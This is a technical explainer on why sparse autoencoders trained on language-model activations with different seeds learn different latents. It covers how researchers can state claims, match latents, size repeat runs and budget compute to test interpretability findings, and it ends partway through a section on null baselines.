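# Research practice for interpretability findings built on unstable sparse dictionaries

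## Sparse dictionaries and why two training runs disagree

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activations of a larger one, usually a language model, to split those activations into parts a person can interpret. It is a standard tool of mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks compute their outputs. Researchers name the parts, draw circuit diagrams with them and switch them off to see how the model's behaviour changes. A second SAE trained on the same activations, but with different random starting weights, often splits them differently.

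Such a tool is needed because a network can represent more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. A feature here means a unit that the studied model itself is hypothesized to use. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that the directions for different features then have to overlap, so reading one picks up some of the others. Superposition is also the usual explanation for single neurons that respond to several unrelated things. An SAE tries to undo the overlap by giving each feature its own direction.

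### What an SAE computes

Take an activation vector x, the list of numbers that the model holds at one layer for one token. The encoder turns x into a much longer list z, and the decoder turns z back into an approximation of x:

z = σ(Ex + e)

x̂ = Dz + d

Training adjusts the matrices E and D and the offsets e and d. The function σ sets most entries of z to zero. Each entry of z belongs to one latent, which has an encoder direction (a row of E) that detects a pattern in x and a decoder direction (a column of D) that adds that pattern to the reconstruction of x. The decoder directions of one trained SAE make up its dictionary, and the number of latents is its width. For a small language model, x might have 768 entries and z 32,768.

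SAE designs differ mostly in how they keep z sparse. The older design uses a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and adds an L1 penalty to the reconstruction error:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

The penalty grows with each unit of activation, so training drives most entries to zero, and a larger λ gives a sparser code. The TopK design replaces the penalty with a σ that keeps the k largest entries and zeroes the rest, so at most k latents are active on any token. A third design, JumpReLU, gives each latent a learned threshold below which its activation is zero.

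These losses favour accurate reconstruction from few active latents. They contain no term for meaning, so whether a latent corresponds to a feature remains a hypothesis. Shi and colleagues point out that an SAE can do well on the usual evaluations while splitting one feature of the network into several latents.

### Runs, matches and the reappearance rate

A run is one complete training of an SAE. The seed is the number that fixes the run's random choices, especially the starting weights. To compare two runs, a researcher first has to pair up their latents, because the order of latents is arbitrary. Shuffling the rows of E and the columns of D in the same way does not change what the SAE computes. *From Plato to Aristotle* (October 2026) lists these permutations and positive rescalings of the latents as the only exact symmetries of an SAE. Standard training removes the rescaling symmetry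 by holding every decoder direction at length 1.

Two latents from different runs are usually counted as a match if their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, which is an angle of about 45 degrees or less. This threshold is stricter than it sounds, because two random directions in 768 dimensions almost always have a cosine similarity close to zero.

With more than two runs, each latent gets a reappearance rate. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, define it by training N + 1 SAEs that differ only in the seed, choosing one as the anchor, and counting for each anchor latent i how many of the other runs contain a match:

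reappearance rate of i = (other runs with a match for i) / N

They pick out two groups of latents, those with a rate of at least 95% and those with a rate of at most 5%. We call the first group recurring latents and the second one-run latents.

### Changing only the seed

Paulo and Belrose (2026) made the problem widely known with an experiment in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on the output of the sixth feedforward layer of Pythia-160M, a small open language model, over the first 8 billion tokens of that model's training corpus. They gave every SAE the same data in the same order, so the runs differed only in their starting weights.

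Their matching rule is stricter than the common one. They computed the best one-to-one pairing of latents twice, once from the encoder directions and once from the decoder directions, and counted a latent as shared only if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both. By that rule, two runs shared 42% of their latents. The similarities formed two clusters, one high and one low, so the result does not come from placing an arbitrary cutoff on a smooth distribution. For an SAE with 131,000 latents on a feedforward layer of Llama 3 8B, a much larger model, the shared fraction was 30%.

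Some of the other 58% have counterparts when more runs are compared. With nine SAEs, each taking its turn as the base for comparison, about 35% of the base latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight. The preprint, Paulo and Belrose (2025), had suggested a higher figure, with close to 60% of learned features possibly depending on the seed. The unmatched share fell slowly as runs were added, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the data better than one that falls to zero. This suggests that some latents would stay unmatched however many runs a researcher could reasonably train.

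The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. An earlier blog post from EleutherAI, both authors' research group, describes the same model, layer, width and matching rule, but reports that two runs share 53% of their latents and that 35% are unmatched with only three runs. The paper doesn't explain the difference. In both versions, a large minority of latents have no counterpart.

How often a latent fires partly explains whether it appears in other runs. In the paper, the latents that fired most often tended to have counterparts in all eight other runs, and the rarest tended to have none. However, many unmatched latents fired more often than the average latent found in all the runs.

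Several training choices moved the overlap:

- Wider dictionaries agreed less.
- A larger k, meaning more active latents per token, also lowered agreement.
- Longer training raised it.
- On GPT-2, SAEs with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs did.

The last point helps explain why earlier work reported more than 90% overlap between seeds on GPT-2, since those SAEs used a ReLU and had fewer latents.

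Gerasimov and colleagues measured two of these effects across many training runs of SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. In the table, explained variance is the share of the variation in activations that the reconstruction captures.

| SAE design | Active latents per token | Explained variance | One-run latents | Recurring latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
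| ReLU with L1 | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

The L1 design is more stable but reconstructs less accurately. JumpReLU matches the explained variance of the densest TopK setting with about a third as many one-run latents, though it uses more active latents. Longer training reduced the share of one-run latents in the main TopK setting until it leveled off near 8% at 10 billion tokens.

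The difference between that 8% and the 35% from Pythia does not show that either team was wrong. Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions, used a narrower dictionary at a different place in a different model, and searched 95 other runs for a match to each latent. The ranking of designs is also unsettled. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found TopK more consistent than the ReLU design on Pythia-160M, with an average similarity of about 0.80 between paired latents. They had tuned each design for consistency, and their average included the many rarely active latents that lowered the ReLU score.

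### One-run latents with good explanations

To check whether the unmatched latents were all noise and could be discarded, Paulo and Belrose had a language model write a short explanation of each latent from examples of its activity. The same model then used the explanation to guess which of 200 text passages activated the latent. Half of them did. The detection score is the fraction of passages the model classified correctly, so random guessing scores about 0.5. The average over all latents was 0.72.

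Latents found in more runs scored higher on average, but a significant fraction of those found in only one run also scored well. One latent, which scored 0.865, responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Its assigned partner in the other run, with a cosine similarity of 0.10, responded to characters inside longer words. Another latent, which scored 0.91, responded to definite articles and similar words in formal legal language. Its partner, with a cosine similarity of 0.27, responded to punctuation and short connecting words. Paulo and Belrose chose these pairs to show the sharpest contrast, so the examples show that such latents exist but are little evidence of how common they are. They also show that a readable explanation doesn't prove a latent will reappear after retraining.

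### Why the runs disagree

Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the SAE loss being nonconvex, meaning that it has many separate low points. Training starts from random weights and moves step by step towards lower loss, so the starting weights determine which low point a run reaches. TopK may increase the disagreement because it is discontinuous, so a tiny change in x can replace one of the top k latents with another. Paulo and Belrose offer this as an explanation of their results and did not test it separately.

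Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, give an example small enough to check by hand. The data contain two features, (1, 0) and (0, 1), which never occur together, and the SAE has two latents. In the correct solution, each feature has its own latent. If training reaches a state where the first latent fires for both features and outputs their average, (½, ½), while the second never fires, the reconstruction is wrong and the total loss is 1, where 0 is possible. The gradient is zero for both the encoder and decoder, so training stops there, although a run with another seed could have reached the correct solution.

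In that example, researchers can at least identify the bad run from its loss, but that isn't always possible. Tang and colleagues also show that, on very sparse data, an SAE with more latents than there are features can reach zero loss while recovering none of the true features.

The other main explanation is that a region of activation space can have several equally good descriptions. For example, in a plane, one run might learn the directions (2, 1) and (2, −1), and another might learn (1, 4) and (1, −4). The point (4, 0) is the sum of the first pair and twice the sum of the second. Every point between the first two directions also lies between the second two, so both runs can reconstruct all of these points exactly, with two active latents and no negative coefficients. But the closest directions across the two pairs have a cosine of about 0.65, so under the 0.7 rule neither latent of the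 first run has a match in the second.

An L1 penalty would break the tie between the two pairs. Once every direction has length 1, rebuilding (4, 0) takes about 4.5 units of activation with the first pair and 16.5 with the second, so the penalty favours the first. That may be one reason L1 SAEs agree more between runs, though the toy case cannot prove it for real models. The data can also break the tie. A point exactly along (2, 1) needs one latent from the first pair and two from the second, so if such points are common, a tight limit on active latents favours the first pair. When the two features nearly always occur together, training a TopK SAE with room for both does not favour either pair.

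Gerasimov and colleagues built a synthetic version of this situation. They created 100 known features in a 32-dimensional space, with 80 in general position and 20 in a single plane, generated data by summing 8 features at a time, and trained TopK SAEs from several seeds. The 80 ordinary features reappeared in nearly every run, while those in the plane had a reappearance rate of about 25%. In GPT-2, the one-run latents also concentrate in lower-dimensional regions that recur from run to run. Gerasimov and colleagues caution that this does not show that every one-run latent in a real model arises this way.

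The ambiguity also arises outside language models. *PhysSAE* (2026) applies SAEs to networks trained to solve physics equations. It reports an average cosine of about 0.35 between paired latents from different seeds, and interprets this as a sign that the seeds had found different but equally valid decompositions.

EleutherAI's post suggested a third possible cause, feature absorption, in which a specific latent (say, for the word "lion") takes over cases that a general one ("starts with L") should have covered, and different seeds absorb different things. In the paper, Paulo and Belrose argue against this as the main cause. Absorption increases with fewer active latents and longer training, while disagreement between seeds decreases under both. They also found no absorption in their own SAEs, but warn that the available test may not detect it in feedforward layers.

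### When theory promises a unique dictionary

A dictionary with more directions than dimensions can still be unique if the data are sparse enough. The main requirement is the spark condition, which Song and colleagues take from earlier work on sparse coding. Under this condition, no two different codes with at most k active latents can produce the same activation, so the activation determines which latents were active and how strongly.

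Song and colleagues rely on a theorem from *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (2011). Suppose that a true dictionary satisfying the spark condition generated the data, with k active entries per example, and that the examples cover enough different combinations of active entries. Then any dictionary that reconstructs the data perfectly with k active entries per example must match the true one, up to the order and scaling of its directions. They argue that TopK training pushes towards these requirements, since it fixes k and minimises reconstruction error.

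The theorem's guarantee may not hold in real training. It requires perfect reconstruction, but the TopK SAEs in the table above leave roughly a tenth of the variance or more unexplained. It also doesn't ensure that training will reach a perfect solution rather than stop at a poor local optimum. Finally, it requires an enormous amount of data. For m latents, the number of examples is k times the square of the number of ways to choose k latents from m, which has more than 360 digits when m = 16,384 and k = 64. That amount is sufficient but far from necessary. In a toy setting with 16 features, TopK SAEs recovered the true dictionary almost completely from 50,000 examples, while the formula gives about 940,000.

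Nobody knows how many features a real model has, so the width will usually be wrong as well. Song and colleagues tested SAEs that were too wide and too narrow on synthetic data. With 160 latents for 80 true features, each SAE recovered the truth well (0.95 on a scale where 1 is perfect), but two runs agreed less (0.77), because several latents could represent the same feature equally well and the choice varied with the seed. With 80 latents for 800 features, recovery fell to 0.75 and agreement to 0.60. Language also has a long tail of rare concepts, and in the synthetic experiments most of the SAEs' latents went to the common features.

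Even when two SAEs share a dictionary and reconstruct equally well, they can activate different latents on the same input, as Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*. They see this on Pythia-160M, where the decoder directions of two TopK runs had an average cosine of 0.81 after the best pairing, but only about 40% of the latents active in either run on a given input were active in both. Their guarantee that dictionary and activations both agree closely requires low error, dense data, concepts that point in clearly different directions when they occur together, and enough variety in which concepts occur together. Ordinary SAEs don't enforce the last two conditions, and Nelson and colleagues suspect that the usual one-layer encoder is too simple to find the right code even when there is only one.

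### What this puts at risk

Claims about a single named latent are the most vulnerable to disagreement between training runs. Suppose a researcher finds a latent for Supreme Court citations, reads its top examples and writes that the model has a feature for such citations. That claim rests on evidence from one run. The latent may reflect something the model uses, or it may be one of several workable ways to divide a region of activation space that also holds other legal text.

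Every node in a circuit diagram carries the same risk. The diagram shows latents as boxes and their influence on one another as arrows, so if a new seed replaces some of the latents, the arrows to and from them are lost too. Song and colleagues make the same point about steering, unlearning and bias removal, where researchers assume that the latent they are changing is well defined and that another run would also find it.

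Lists of concepts also mislead people who take a missing concept as evidence that the model does not represent it. Only the first of the two Pythia SAEs had a latent for Supreme Court citations, though both were trained on the same activations in the same order. An auditor who trained only the second might have searched for that latent, found punctuation and word fragments, and reported that the model does not represent the concept.

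## Stating the claim and planning the runs that could refute it

Suppose a researcher adds the direction of a dictionary's Supreme Court latent to a model's activations and reports that the model writes more legal citations. A colleague examines the same latent and reports that the model has a feature for Supreme Court citations. If retraining the dictionary produces no such latent, the steering result still stands, but the claim about a feature becomes doubtful. Researchers should therefore decide exactly what they are claiming before they retrain, because the claim determines which repeat experiment could refute it.

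### Six kinds of claim

| Claim | Repeat that could refute it | Harmless instability |
|---|---|---|
| This direction has this effect | The same intervention on new prompts | Other runs have no match for the latent |
| The model has a feature for X | New seeds and new data, with no matching latent | The latent's number changes, or unrelated latents change |
| These are all the features for X | Any run with a further latent for X, especially a wider one | Latents for other concepts change |
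| There is no feature for X | Any run with a latent for X | Latents for other concepts change |
| These latents form a circuit | New seeds at every layer involved, with the same interventions | Several latents take over the role of one |
| This detector works | New inputs, such as other topics or languages | Any latent changes on retraining, if the detector itself stays the same |

A claim about a direction is about a fixed vector, so later dictionary training runs cannot change the effect of adding it to the activations. Calling the direction a feature is a stronger claim, because it implies that the model itself uses this unit, so comparable runs should keep finding it. If a new run splits a citation latent into one for court names and another for volume numbers, the model may still represent citations, but the evidence that it uses a single unit to do so is much weaker.

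One counterexample refutes a claim of completeness or absence, but no number of agreeing runs can prove it. Suppose ten latents represent X, and each independently appears in 80% of runs. A single run then contains all ten only 11% of the time (0.8^10), so a list from one run will usually be incomplete. Pooling five runs would capture all ten more than 99% of the time. Real latents vary in how often they appear, and even a large pool can miss those that appear in only a few percent of runs.

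Circuits have more parts that can fail to reappear. If each of ten latents reappears in 90% of runs, a new run contains all ten about 35% of the time, again assuming independence. Li (2026) shows in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* that the arrows between latents are fragile too. An attribution graph predicts how changing one latent will alter the latents at the next layer. Zeroing single latents in five public pairs of TopK SAEs changed which latents were active at the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases, whereas the standard graph assumes that the active set stays the same. On one pair, the standard graph's median error was 0.739, where predicting no change scores 1. Selecting the top k again from the predicted scores cut the error to 0.121.

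When a researcher compares circuits across seeds, an arrow may be missing from the second run only because a latent was slightly too weak to make the top k. When Li transferred a graph from one seed's SAEs to another's and kept only the latents active there, much of the graph disappeared. The missing part lay on latents just below the TopK cutoff. Repeating the intervention and measuring the model's output is a better test. Li's improved graph predicted the latents more accurately, but it predicted the model's output on subject-verb agreement less accurately.

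If a latent is claimed to be a detector, testing it on new inputs matters more than retraining with new seeds, because it could recur in every run and miss the same inputs each time. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested latents in Gemma-3-27B whose automatic labels described a topic or meaning. Each latent had to fire on an English sentence and on a reworded Russian version of it. These latents missed the same sentence in Serbian up to four times as often as they missed an English paraphrase. Karne treats the size of this gap as an upper bound, because selecting latents on English and Russian inflates it. The latents also missed Serbian in Cyrillic up to 1.35 times as often as Serbian in Latin script, although a fixed rule converts one script into the other.

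Retraining matters for a detector only when the claim is about the method that produced it. A new seed could yield a detector that fails, which would be evidence against the method but not against the original detector.

### What to change between runs

A reappearance rate depends on what the researcher changed between runs. Paulo and Belrose changed only the starting weights, as did Gerasimov and colleagues, who trained every run on the same activations in the same order. That design shows how much the starting weights matter, but not whether a latent would reappear after training on different text.

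Other designs also change the data order. Li trained six pairs of SAEs from different seeds, plus two pairs that shared their starting weights but saw the data in different orders. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), each training seed sets both the starting weights and the token order. The paper uses separate seeds for random choices during measurement, such as which latents to sample. This is worth copying because it lets a researcher retrain an SAE without also changing how the test is done.

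For a finding about the model, it is usually more urgent to learn whether a latent reappears under ordinary variation in training than why it disappears. With few runs to spend, it therefore makes sense to change the seed, data order and data sample together. If the latent fails to reappear, pairs of runs that differ in one factor can then locate the cause.

Changing an SAE's width or sparsity changes its training task. A wider dictionary may split one latent into several, and a larger k lets more latents contribute to each reconstruction. Repeats that estimate a reappearance rate should therefore keep both settings fixed. Runs at other widths are still useful for testing claims of completeness or absence, because any new latent for X would be evidence against them.

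### How many runs are enough

Gerasimov and colleagues treat each other run as an independent trial in which a given latent has a match with probability p. The chance of a match in all of n other runs is then p to the power n. If p were 0.4, for example, a latent would match in four out of four runs only 2.6% of the time. The one-sided 95% lower bound is the value of p at which a perfect record would happen 5% of the time:

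lower bound = 0.05^(1/n)

The same reasoning gives an upper bound for a latent that matches in none of the other runs.

| Other runs | Match in all: rate is at least | Match in none: rate is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 8 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| 59 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

A perfect record over two runs is therefore weak evidence. Four matches in four runs rule out a latent that appears in only a third of runs, but not one that appears in half. A researcher needs 59 matches in 59 runs to show with this confidence that a latent belongs in the recurring group, which requires a rate of at least 95%. A single miss in eight runs reduces the lower bound on the rate from 0.69 to 0.53. Two matches in four runs are almost useless because they are compatible with any rate from about 0.10 to 0.90.

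The column for latents without matches shows that a latent with no counterpart in the other eight runs of the nine-run Pythia experiment could still have a reappearance rate of up to 0.31. Eight misses are therefore not enough to show that it belongs in the one-run group.

These bounds assume that the researcher chose the latent before looking at the other runs. A latent with a true match rate of 0.5 will match in four out of four runs one time in 16, so among 1,000 such latents, about 60 would have a perfect record by luck. If a researcher screens the whole dictionary and keeps the latents that matched in every run, only runs not used in the screening give a fair estimate of their match rates.

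Claiming that an SAE has no latent for X requires a different calculation. Suppose 30% of runs produce such a latent. The chance that five runs all miss it is 0.7 to the fifth power, or 17%, so an auditor who relied on them would wrongly report absence about one time in six. Nine runs reduce the risk to 4%. If only 10% of runs produce the latent, the auditor needs 29 runs to get below 5%. Even then, the result applies only to this kind of SAE under these settings, and the model might represent X in a form that such SAEs always miss.

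### Short runs understate agreement

The obvious way to do more runs with the same compute is to train each one on less data. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, measured what is lost by doing this. They trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, Pythia-160M and Qwen3-8B, using 5, 25 or 50 million activations (one per token), and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. The designs were ReLU, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka BatchTopK. BatchTopK limits the number of active latents across a whole batch, so k is an average per token. Matryoshka training requires the early part of the dictionary to reconstruct the activations on its own.

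A BatchTopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B, with 16,384 latents and k = 80, reconstructed activations almost as well after 5 million training tokens as after 500 million. Its loss recovered was 0.979 at 5 million tokens and 0.987 at 500 million. Loss recovered measures how well the model still predicts the next token when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activation. It is 1 if predictions get no worse, and 0 if they get as bad as when the activation is set to zero. The score for automatic explanations also changed little, from 0.815 to 0.821.

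The latents themselves were much further from the reference. Ghosh and colleagues used the same strict matching rule as Paulo and Belrose, and the table gives the share of latents that met it.

| Model | SAE design | 5M tokens | 25M tokens | 50M tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 2.2% | 16.9% | 28.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | ReLU | 28.4% | 41.1% | 47.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | BatchTopK | 1.1% | 8.8% | 18.2% |
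| Qwen3-8B | ReLU | 18.6% | 25.2% | 29.5% |
| Pythia-160M | BatchTopK | 1.7% | 8.4% | 14.9% |
| Pythia-160M | ReLU | 23.5% | 29.1% | 32.2% |

The short runs look much better under a looser rule that counts a latent as matched whenever the encoder and decoder pairings pick the same partner in the reference, whatever the similarity. In the Gemma BatchTopK run at 5 million tokens, 67% of the latents met this rule. But partners matched this way can be unrelated. In one ReLU example with an average similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, a latent for medical vocabulary was paired with one for mathematical expressions and code.

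Each of these percentages compares a short run with a single long run, so they do not measure agreement between seeds. Without a second 500-million-token SAE, we cannot tell how high the percentages could have gone. The runs may also have shared their starting weights. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the latent has the same number in both SAEs, which would be very unlikely if the runs had been seeded independently. If they did share a seed, independent runs might agree even less.

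It is also unclear whether the gain comes from more data or from more training steps. Ghosh and colleagues write that they kept the number of steps fixed, but also that training used each selected activation once, with a batch size of 2,048. Using each activation once would take about 2,400 steps for 5 million activations and about 244,000 for 500 million. This matters little for planning repeats, because a run scaled down to save compute usually has both less data and fewer steps.

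The overall trend fits the earlier evidence that longer training raises agreement between seeds, so a latent that fails to reappear in short runs might reappear in longer ones. If the original SAE was trained on 500 million tokens and the repeats on 50 million, a poor match is weak evidence against the finding. At least one repeat should use as many tokens as the original before researchers abandon the finding.

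The method of choosing the smaller sample also matters. Ghosh and colleagues compared random sampling with a method that favours activations far from those already chosen. At 5 million tokens on Gemma-2-2B, the second method raised the average length of the activation vectors by 29%. It gave better automatic explanations in 79% of matched comparisons, but its reconstruction was worse. Random sampling is safer for repeat runs because it keeps the distribution of activations the same.

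Short training is less of a problem for claims about a direction or a detector, since a researcher can test those directly. An SAE trained with little compute is good enough for this purpose if it yields a useful detector.

### Why released SAEs may not count as repeats

SAEs from a public collection may not be independent runs. Google DeepMind (2024) released Gemma Scope, a collection of more than 400 SAEs for Gemma 2 that covers every layer of the 2B and 9B models. Paulo and Belrose learned from DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in the collection started from the same random seed. They warn that this may explain why another group found good matches between the latents of adjacent layers. A match between two of these SAEs could partly reflect their shared starting point, so it cannot replace a match between independent runs.

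The newer collection covers five Gemma 3 models, from 270M to 27B parameters, with a wider range of settings at four depths in each. At those depths, it includes additional random seeds for exactly one combination of width and sparsity, according to *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025). This conflicts with Li's stated reason for training new SAEs, which was that no public release had a second training seed. But Li worked on Pythia-70M, so the extra Gemma seeds would not have helped.

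Anyone using these seeds should check the release files to see which combination the seeds cover and whether the data order also changed. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* describes training these SAEs with a version of the Matryoshka method, so agreement between them may not carry over to ordinary TopK or ReLU dictionaries.

In Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues also initialized the SAEs for the instruction-tuned models from those for the pretrained models, then trained them further on chat data. They initialized the multi-layer versions from single-layer ones. A latent that appears in both the pretrained and instruction-tuned SAEs may therefore have been carried over from initialization.

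### What repeats cost

The sizes of the SAE and the model are enough for a rough estimate of compute. The encoder and decoder each have d × m weights, where d is the length of the activation vector and m is the SAE's width, and training takes about six operations per token for each of these weights. Producing the activations takes about two operations per token for each model weight up to the chosen layer. The estimates below assume a GPU that sustains 100 trillion operations per second, about a third of the peak speed of an Nvidia A100.

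| Setting | One run | Five separate runs | Five runs on shared activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 16,384 latents, 1B tokens | 0.7 hours | 3.7 hours | 2.4 hours |
| Gemma-2-2B, 16,384 latents, 500M tokens | 3.4 hours | 17 hours | 6 hours |
| Pythia-160M, 32,768 latents, 8B tokens | 9 hours | 45 hours | 36 hours |

Sharing activations helps most with Gemma, because running the language model accounts for about 80% of the compute in a single run, and feeding the same activations to five SAEs avoids repeating it. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, the five Gemma runs would cost about $12. Slow data loading and inefficient code could easily make the real cost several times higher, but that would still be cheap compared with the researcher's time.

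For small models, even the demanding standard of 59 matches is feasible, since sixty separate GPT-2 runs would take about 44 GPU-hours. Training a larger SAE, with 131,072 latents on Llama 3 8B, takes about 43 times as much arithmetic per token as training the GPT-2 SAE in the table, not counting the computation for the larger language model itself.

The drawback of shared activations is that every SAE trains on the same data. A simple fix is to generate twice as many activations and train each SAE on its own random half, in its own order. Any two SAEs will still share about half of their data, so their samples will differ less than if each SAE had fresh text. This approach would take about 8 GPU-hours for four new Gemma SAEs at 500 million tokens each.

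### A minimum plan

For a claim that the model has a feature for X, a small budget is enough for the following:

1. Choose the latent, write down the claim and the matching rule, and decide what result would count against it. Do this before training the repeats.
2. Train four repeats with new seeds and different random halves of the activations. Keep the width, sparsity and number of training tokens the same as in the original run.
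3. If all four contain a match, report 4 out of 4 and the lower bound of 0.47. This supports saying that the latent often reappears, but not that it nearly always does.
4. If the results are mixed, train more runs or weaken the claim. How often a latent fires gives some hint of whether it will recur, but does not replace the extra runs.

A claim of completeness or absence calls for at least one additional run with a wider dictionary and a search of every run for latents related to X. A run with four times as many latents on the same stream of Gemma activations would add about 2.5 GPU-hours. Five runs in total still leave the 17% risk of missing a concept that only 30% of runs find, so "we did not find a latent for X in five runs" is a safer conclusion than "the model has no feature for X".

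For a circuit, the four repeats have to cover every layer in the diagram, which multiplies the cost of SAE training by the number of layers. It may be better to repeat only the part of the circuit that the main conclusion depends on. For a detector or a steering direction, the money is better spent on new inputs than on new SAEs. A researcher with no budget for repeats can still report what the direction does, without claiming that it is a feature of the model.

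## Matching latents between runs

A result such as "4 out of 4 runs contain a match" depends on what counts as a match, so the matching rule belongs in the plan, next to the number of runs.

### Pairing latents by direction

The usual procedure compares decoder directions:

1. Divide every decoder direction by its length, so that each has length 1.
2. Compute the cosine similarity of every latent in run A with every latent in run B. For directions of length 1, this is the dot product.
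3. Pair the latents. One option gives each latent in A its most similar latent in B, its nearest neighbour. The other is the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity, which the Hungarian algorithm finds exactly.
4. Optionally, compare the encoder directions of each pair and require them to agree too.
5. Keep the pairs whose similarity reaches the threshold, usually 0.7.

Suppose two runs have three latents each, with these similarities:

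| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.92 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| A2 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.08 |
| A3 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.30 |

Nearest-neighbour matching pairs both A1 and A2 with B1, and A3 with B3. One-to-one matching allows B1 only one partner, so it pairs A2 with B2 instead. The three pairs then have similarities of 0.92, 0.71 and 0.30, with a mean of 0.64. Two of the three reach 0.7, so the matched share is 67%.

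A2 only narrowly meets the threshold under both methods. At a threshold of 0.72, it would still match under nearest neighbour (0.74) but not under one-to-one matching (0.71). A stricter version of nearest neighbour counts a pair only if each latent is the other's closest. Under this rule, A2 has no match at any threshold, because its closest latent, B1, is closer to A1.

Nearest-neighbour matching suits a reappearance rate because it tests whether the new run contains anything close to a given latent. However, one latent in the new run can match several old ones, which makes the two dictionaries look more alike than they are. One-to-one matching prevents this, but each latent's result then depends on all the others. It also maximises total similarity, not the number of matches. For example, if two old latents have similarities of (0.99, 0.71) and (0.71, 0.45) to two new ones, it chooses the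 pairs with similarities 0.99 and 0.45, although the other pairing has two matches above 0.7.

The choice of matching method may matter little in large dictionaries. When Gerasimov and colleagues replaced nearest neighbour with the Hungarian algorithm, 97.8% of the latents matched by at least one method were matched by both. Nearest neighbour needs far fewer computing resources because it can process the similarities in blocks, while the Hungarian algorithm's running time grows with the cube of the dictionary width.

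### Averages and shares

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, the published version of their position paper, summarise agreement with the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC). For two dictionaries with n latents each, it is the average similarity under the best one-to-one pairing:

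PW-MCC = (1/n) × max over pairings π of Σ |cos(aᵢ, b_π(i))|

Here aᵢ is a decoder direction from the first run and b_π(i) is its partner in the second. With more than two runs, Song and colleagues average over all pairs of runs. Their largest computation, for 65,536 latents on Gemma-2-2B, took a few hours on an ordinary multi-core processor. They found that two or three runs were enough for a stable average, which is plausible because the average pools thousands of latents. A claim about one latent still requires the larger numbers of runs calculated earlier.

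The absolute value in the formula counts two opposite directions as a perfect match. That suits some kinds of dictionary learning, but activations in a standard SAE are never negative, so a latent that adds a direction cannot replace one that subtracts it. Keeping the sign is better for a claim about a single latent.

Song and colleagues report a PW-MCC of about 0.80 for TopK SAEs, while Paulo and Belrose found that 30% of latents were shared on Llama 3 8B. The figures differ partly because PW-MCC is a mean cosine similarity and the 30% is the share of latents above a similarity threshold. If 30% of pairs had a cosine of 0.95 and the rest had 0.69, the mean would be 0.77 even though the matched share was only 30%.

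That cannot be the whole explanation. In two of Song and colleagues' runs, 13,640 of the 16,383 pairs had a similarity above 0.58. The average was 0.80, so between about half and 83% of the pairs reached 0.7. Even the low end is above the 42% that Paulo and Belrose found on the same model, Pythia-160M.

Several differences between the experiments could account for the rest. Paulo and Belrose also required the encoders to agree, and their dictionaries were twice as wide for Pythia and eight times as wide for Llama. They used the output of a feedforward layer, while Song and colleagues used the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output, and tuned their settings for consistency. The difference in training length should have had the opposite effect, since Song and colleagues used 500 million tokens and Paulo and Belrose used 8 billion.

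Sparsity alone can change the average agreement between runs. In *Beyond SAEs* (2026), the agreement of TopK SAEs on GPT-2 Small fell from 0.79 with 32 active latents to 0.72 with 128. A ReLU SAE with about 134 active latents scored 0.84, so TopK did not show the advantage on this model that Song and colleagues found on Pythia.

The overall average is also a poor guide for claims about rare concepts, because rare latents can match much less closely between runs. In Song and colleagues' TopK runs, the average cosine was 0.80 overall, but 0.51 for pairs that fired at most 2.4 times per million tokens and 0.96 for the most active pairs.

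Song and colleagues tested whether latents with higher cosine similarity are also closer in meaning. They had a language model explain both latents in a pair, then rate the similarity of the two explanations from 1 to 10.

| Cosine similarity | Average rating of the explanations | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.58 to 1.00 | 8.3 | 13,640 |
| 0.34 to 0.58 | 4.1 | 1,423 |
| 0.20 to 0.34 | 3.3 | 975 |
| 0.11 to 0.20 | 2.2 | 311 |
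| 0.07 to 0.11 | 1.7 | 34 |

The explanations mostly agree in the top group and mostly differ below it. But the top group is too broad to show whether 0.7 is a good threshold, and each score is an average over only 20 pairs.

### What chance alone produces

A mean similarity is hard to interpret without a null baseline, the score that the same measure gives when there is nothing real to find. Each latent gets the best partner out of thousands, and even among random directions, the best of thousands will have a positive cosine. For n random directions in d dimensions, a good approximation when d is large is:

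best cosine by chance ≈ (expected largest of n standard normal draws) / √d

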